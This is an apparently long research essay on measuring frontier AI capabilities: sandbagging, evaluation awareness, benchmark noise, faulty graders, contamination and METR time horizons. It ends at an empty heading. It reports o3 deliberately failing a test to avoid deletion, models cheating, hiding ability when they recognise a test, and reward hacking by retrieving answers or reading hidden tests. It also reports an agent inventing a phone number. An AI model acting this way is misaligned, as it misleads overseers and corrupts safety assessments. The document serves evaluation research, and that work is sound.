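The blue team's solutions came from a model stronger than the ones it was testing. Developers testing their best model have no stronger model to provide solutions. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) examines what abilities a tester can recover with only weaker models as teachers. Ryd and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible but wrong answers to problems in olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

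The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o mini, the stronger of the two teachers, recovered 85 to 94% of the models' true performance. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, recovery in mathematics fell to 40%. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed because the models learned to write convincing wrong answers that the teacher rewarded, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99%, even with the weaker teacher. Fine-tuning got the models to try to answer correctly again, so reinforcement learning had genuine attempts to reward.

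The method can work much less well when models can tell training from real use. When Ryd and colleagues repeated the experiment with such models, recovery with the weakest teacher fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. These models could answer correctly during training and hide their ability again afterwards. How much developers can rely on the method therefore depends partly on how well models can make this distinction.

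### How well models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which are which. They summarise the answers as an *area under the curve*, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

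Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured this in nine leading models using 1,000 records. The best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. On *agentic* records, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, the best score was 0.95.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with Needham and colleagues' 0.83 because the records and questions differed.

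Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. Scores also depended on which model had written the answers in the real-use records. Every model, regardless of developer, judged records written by Claude to be more like real use. Such an effect could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

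Asking a model directly probably overstates what it would notice during a test, because the question draws attention to the possibility. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and a model that sandbags on other tests could also sandbag on this one.

Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on its answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six open-weight models, with an area under the curve above 0.7 in each. But a signal that a probe can read may not affect what the model does.

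Reading what models write while they work gives lower figures. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. Developers who search only for remarks like "this looks like a test" will therefore miss most cases where a model could recognise a test. Chinese models also make such remarks. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

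More realistic tests should help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the test environment, such as an unrealistic computer system, from clues in the task itself. Testers can improve the environment, but a model can still reasonably suspect a test if nobody normally gives it such dangerous tasks. For example, a request to attack a hospital would be suspicious even if the testers had replicated the hospital's network perfectly.

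### Recognising a test and doing worse on it

A model that recognises a test may still do its best, or even score higher than it should by using that knowledge to find a shortcut. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, separates recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

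There is some evidence that recent models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick and tentative experiment on one task, and it measured the model's conduct without testing whether the model hides skill.

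Anthropic's own figures have a similar limitation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers examined records of its behavioural audits and readings of the models' internal signals. In 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that became more careful would count the same as one that became less careful.

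The clearest case of a model deliberately doing worse comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which O'Brien describes. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to protect itself. This shows that a model can sandbag without being trained to. But the note gave o3 a reason to fail, which an ordinary chemistry test doesn't. To find out how often a model scores lower just because it recognizes a test, testers would have to give it the same tasks with and without signs of a test, or train it on correct solutions and see whether its score jumps.

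### How planted hiding may differ from the real thing

Hiding that testers plant may be easier to undo than hiding that develops during ordinary training. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well shortly before locking them, which may have left the skill easy to recover. They examined part of this problem with very small models on an artificial task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The number of examples was still small, but a model whose hiding was not planted might also resist the training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

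Sometimes a method works only because of how the researchers made the model hide its abilities. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, the models underperformed because of an instruction in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The training recovered their abilities by making them worse at following system prompts in general, so it would probably do little for a model whose sandbagging had another cause. Ryd and colleagues' models also hid their abilities in response to a system prompt, so the high recovery rates in that study may partly reflect the same effect. More generally, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the way researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easily others can interpret it.

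In other respects, planted hiding may be harder to find than hiding a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues' red team built the hiding into its models, so the models didn't have to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed the strategy itself might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could read it. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

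Even if planted and natural hiding were alike, the experiments would cover only abilities that people can already measure. Ryd and colleagues showed that weak teachers can recover a great deal of hidden ability, but they could measure how much only because they had the right answers. People can't demonstrate superhuman skills and may not be able to grade them. Testers would have to train a model on problems they can grade and hope that it also stopped hiding its ability on the others, but this approach didn't work with Oak.

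## How a benchmark score goes wrong

Developers publish far more benchmark scores than experiments on hidden abilities, and a score can mislead even when the model does its best. Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 70 of 100 security tasks. The model may have been lucky, or the testers may have run it in an unsuitable setup. Some tasks may be faulty, and the model may have seen or looked up some of the answers. Even an accurate score can be a poor measure of the ability the developer wants to assess.

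### Chance

Testers usually treat the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. Another 100 tasks from the pool would give a somewhat different score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, then

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 70% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 61% to 79%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that fails every task, which is why that case needs the separate calculation described earlier.

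The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, such as several questions about one document. Suppose the 100 security tasks consist of 20 programs with five flaws each. Results from the same program will tend to agree, so statisticians multiply the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a cluster. Here *m* is 5, and if *ρ* is 0.5, the multiplier is 3. The interval becomes √3 times as wide and runs from about 54% to 86%.

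Comparing two models can be more precise than measuring either one if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose a new model solves 350 of 500 tasks and an old one solves 325, a lead of 5 points. If testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the new model may be no better. But suppose a task-by-task comparison shows that the new model solved 35 tasks the old one missed and missed 10 the old one solved. Both models had the same result on each of the other 455 tasks, so the difficulty of those tasks no longer adds noise to the comparison. The interval narrows to about 2.4 to 7.6 points, which is good evidence of a real improvement. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes results for each task, or at least how many tasks each model solved that the other missed.

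A model's score also changes when the model repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs with three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at "temperature 0", a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word. The paper concludes that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Averaging ten runs of each task would cut a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.5, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 500 tasks.

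### The setup

The prompt, scaffold and token budget can all change a score. GPT-4 Turbo's score, for example, jumped with a new scaffold. In coding tests, the computer the model works on can also affect the score, because the model installs software and runs programs on it during the test.

Anthropic noticed that the computer running a benchmark can affect scores when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power the benchmark recommends for it, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed those limits briefly.

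Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed. The company ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut environment errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Above that limit, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

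The extra memory allowed the model to use methods that would otherwise have crashed. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data science software, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours economical models over those that make good use of heavy tools, and a generous limit does the reverse. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

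Technical trouble can also remove tasks from a test. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing problems could change the score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points.

### One model, 70% or 100%

Much larger differences appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

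In July, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the standard scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When the record of play grew too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

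OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested later models both ways and found even larger gaps. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that keeps the reasoning and compacts the history. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both this result and users' complaints about the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which is also the source of the figures below for Google's and Anthropic's models.

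| Model | Standard scaffold | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure given |

The standard scaffold also made GPT-6 Astra's score depend heavily on how much reasoning the testers asked for. Across six effort settings, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run without it.

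ARC Prize publishes both figures because they serve different purposes. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same plain interface, so it suits comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by that measure. The adapter better shows what a well-equipped model can do, which is what matters in tests for dangerous abilities. A developer that had used only the standard scaffold would have seriously underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". He finds this acceptable if the settings are available to all customers and the testers report them along with the cost.

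### Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark for AI agents needs an automatic way to check whether a long and messy piece of work succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for such tests. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it completed the task.

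Their most striking example violates the condition about ability. τ-bench simulates customer service, and some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should leave those bookings unchanged. An agent that returned an empty response every time therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

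Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any work. KernelBench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its randomly generated test inputs missed many errors. For CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, the checklist helped its developers remove an overestimate of 33 points. An error that large could decide whether a model appears to have crossed a capability threshold.

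Faulty graders can also fail correct work, as OpenAI found when it investigated why progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. OpenAI had built this benchmark in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. For each problem, the model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the repair. The grader runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

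The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never used that name, so a model that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. Other tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three bugs.

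The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. The slowdown may therefore have had little to do with the models' abilities.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher together judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests reject good solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best models, which scored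 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones.

### Answers the model has seen before

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already learned what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the problem description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1, and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

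This is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It is hard to avoid here because the bugs, the repairs and the discussions about them are all on the public web. To check how widespread it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair when given only the problem's identification number.

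These conversations prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many points it added to their scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, partly because they knew details that the problems left unstated. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete solution.

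### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with internet access can look up the answer instead of remembering it. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and trains its own models, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor examined 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. The model usually found the fixed file or a discussion of the fix on the web, and sometimes it searched the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report.

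Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes that relied on retrieval had made up about 55% of all tasks, so a 14-point drop suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks unaided. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of these drops may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor also promotes its own private benchmark, so it benefits from doubts about public ones, although its own model had the worst result in the study.

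The effect on comparisons between models may matter more than the effect on any one score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 appeared to be almost 15 points better than Opus 4.6. When the models could not look up the answers, its lead was 6 points. Opus 4.6 had hardly looked anything up, so more than half of the apparent progress came from retrieval. OpenAI's models showed smaller gaps. Jain also found that models tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

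The purpose of a test determines whether retrieving an answer counts as *reward hacking*, meaning a high score earned without doing the intended task. A programmer who finds an existing repair online has done a good job, but a developer testing whether a model can discover unreported flaws learns nothing about that ability from a run in which the model found the answer on a website.

Clear cases of reward hacking also occur. One agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its program. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where a model's program could read them. Zhu and colleagues cite research on a milder version of the problem, which found that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair. That figure measures weak grading, since an agent can submit a bad repair by mistake. Testers have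 to read the records to tell such mistakes from deliberate shortcuts.

Sometimes the model gets the idea for a shortcut from the test. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using a program installed on the test machine. The installed version was newer than the bug, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

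### Whether the test measures the right thing

Testers could remove all these errors and still have a test that measures the wrong ability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Quiz questions about computer security, for example, have low construct validity as a measure of skill at breaking into networks.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how designers of language model benchmarks link tasks to the abilities they are meant to represent. It argues that weak links lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policies without solid evidence. It includes a checklist that can make designers define the ability and justify their choice of tasks, but they still need evidence that the justification is right.

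Psychologists have long used two kinds of evidence to check whether a test measures what it is meant to, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 AI benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same ability agree, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities don't agree too closely. If a test of finding software flaws ranks models in exactly the same order as a test of general programming, it may be measuring general programming skill, and a developer couldn't use it to argue that a model is good at programming but poor at hacking.

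ARC-AGI-3 is a good illustration because its designers are open about its limits. They expected models to need more actions than people, even when the models could finish the games. But GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers this a major advance in learning unfamiliar environments, but not proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

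*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives a more general reason why benchmarks may overstate ability. A task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also specified precisely enough to train on. Developers' training tasks increasingly resemble benchmark tasks, so even if the exact questions are kept secret, a model may become very good at that kind of work without improving as much at work that can't be graded automatically.

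### Scores that are too low

Contamination and lenient graders can make models look better than they are, while strict graders and poor scaffolds can make them look worse. A standard benchmark score is also biased downward because it usually comes from one model making one attempt at each task, whereas users can try again or switch to another model.

*The Capability Frontier* estimates how much this matters, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks in areas such as coding, medicine and reasoning. For each level of spending, it calculates the best score possible by choosing the right model for each question. At the same cost as the best single model, this cuts the error rate by an average of 54%. Also choosing among several attempts at each question cuts it by 82%. If the best single model scored 80%, an 82% cut in errors would raise the score to 96.4%. The study corrects for the fact that the highest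 of several noisy results is partly luck.

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", refers to errors. The calculation also assumes that the person choosing among the models' answers always knows which one is right. That is reasonable for an attacker, who can see whether a program gains control of a machine, but not for a patient with three conflicting answers to a medical question. And because the calculation describes what a group of models can do together, it can't show that any one developer's model is better than its score. It does show that an attacker with access to several models may be more capable than any of their system cards suggests.

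### Long tests in the real world

Some researchers have responded to these problems by giving an agent one long, realistic task and closely studying what it does. *Open-World Evaluations* describes a test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest, including security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review process that takes days.

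The test used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw, on a computer that the agent could control almost fully. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where to find its login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

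The researchers told the agent that it was in a test. This would be a serious weakness in a test of honesty, but it matters less here because an app in the App Store proves that the agent can publish one. The researchers also found problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for one, and Apple approved the app even though its sound button did nothing.

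The method lacks much of what makes benchmarks useful. Other teams can't repeat the test exactly, because websites and review procedures change, and a later agent might find an account of the first attempt online. A few runs aren't enough to rank models, since the same model may do better or worse the next time. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the standard used earlier to calculate an upper limit after repeated failures. Experts have to judge the result, and they can miss things in records hundreds of millions of words and symbols long. It can also be hard to tell how much of the success is due to the people who stepped in.

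Even experts may disagree about what such a test has shown. When Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, some observers saw months of expert work done in days. Others pointed out that the compiler fell far short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. *Open-World Evaluations* recommends stating in advance which ability the test is meant to measure. One long test can then be strong evidence that a model can do something, but a benchmark is better for estimating how often the model succeeds and whether it beats its predecessor.

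### Which errors more money can fix

Developers can predictably reduce sampling error by paying for more tasks. For a model that scores about 70%, an interval of plus or minus 3 points takes about 900 independent tasks. That many quiz questions would be cheap. But 900 tasks at $1,000 each, which is what the iPhone app cost, would come to $900,000, not including pay for experts to design and judge the other tasks.

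A larger budget also lets a developer try more setups. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds and six levels of effort, cost about $360,000 in total. In those runs, the choice of scaffold mattered far more than the level of effort. Trying more setups can raise a developer's lower bound on the model's capability, but it can't establish an upper bound.

Faulty tasks can usually be repaired, but finding them takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audits needed five or six engineers per task. AI agents can now do part of the checking, but they can't fully replace the engineers yet. In the cases the agents flagged, their choice of fault category overlapped with the engineers' 74% of the time, and the engineers found more tests that checked too little. Blocking access to published answers takes much less work, and Jain did it by changing the test environment. Contamination from training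 is harder to undo, because a developer can't easily remove what a model has learned. The usual remedy, which OpenAI now favours, is to pay experts to write new tasks and keep them private. These tasks are useful only as long as they stay out of training data.

Construct validity improves least when a developer adds more of the same test items. With 10,000 old programs instead of 40, the developer could estimate very precisely how well the model attacks old programs. It would learn more about the threat to hospitals by paying for a few supervised attacks on a real hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, and checking whether the models that score highest on the old programs also get furthest into the network.

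## Tasks timed against people, and indexes built from many tests

A score of 70% on one benchmark says little about how hard the tasks were and isn't directly comparable to 70% on another. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, avoids both problems by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It reports a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

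*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasts of AI progress build on this trend, so their accuracy depends partly on how well METR can measure it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary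 average does. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time a task took during quality checks.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Staff use AI tools to help search the roughly 1,000 runs for reward hacking, and they check whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

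The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and P is ½, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 to 10 minutes changes the exponent by the same amount as going from 5 to 10 hours.

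For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts success rates of 92% on 15-minute tasks, 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 80% at about 48 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is similar for real models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, the 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's first estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

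### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon is a measure of difficulty, though people often take it to be the length of time a model can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

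A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying will therefore not help on many of the tasks.

METR times people who are new to the project, and a programmer who works with the same code every day would often be quicker. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Its tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found in its first paper that agents did much worse on messier tasks, and in later research that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic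 tests.

### Why the estimate becomes loose near the top

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. An invented example shows what happens when few of them are left. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and the testers already know that the model's slope is 0.6. If the model solves a share *p* of the ten, rearranging the formula gives

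*h* = 16 hours × 2^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/0.6)

| 16-hour tasks solved, out of 10 | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 26 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
| 9 | 203 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

Solving a seventh task adds 17 hours to the estimate, while solving a ninth adds more than 120. Luck alone can easily change the number solved by one or two. A model with a true success rate of 70% on such tasks would solve six or fewer about 35% of the time and eight or more about 38% of the time. Two fair tests of the same model could therefore give horizons of 26 and 79 hours.

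Longer tasks would fix this. A model with a 43-hour horizon would fail about three-quarters of a set of 160-hour tasks, and those failures would rule out the highest estimates. METR's actual calculation also uses shorter tasks, which helps, but METR has to estimate the slope too, which adds uncertainty. Faulty tasks also distort estimates more near the top of the range. If one of the ten tasks in the example were impossible, a model that could solve the other nine would appear to have a limit of about 200 hours.

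### How the scale ran out in 2026

METR anticipated the problem and in January 2026 released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in the new estimates, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

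| Model | 50% time horizon, in hours | 95% interval, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 or more | 8.5 to 55 |

The larger task set stayed useful for only a few weeks. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take people. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released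 two and a half months earlier.

David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter Understanding AI quoted him and concluded that the latest Claude Opus was better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell by how much. The apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical accident.

Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, according to a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

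On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer could still use the result as evidence that the model was good at long software tasks, but the upper end of the interval was much weaker evidence that the model lacked some ability.

In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on its abilities, but couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still thought it probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence, including an open-ended research task in which it made poor choices and focused on the wrong measures of success. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set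 a limit from testing alone.

METR has since relied more on comparisons between models. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. This judgement rested mainly on one task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. It supports the claim that the newer model is better, but it doesn't establish how long the tasks either model can complete would take a person.

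### The November 2026 update

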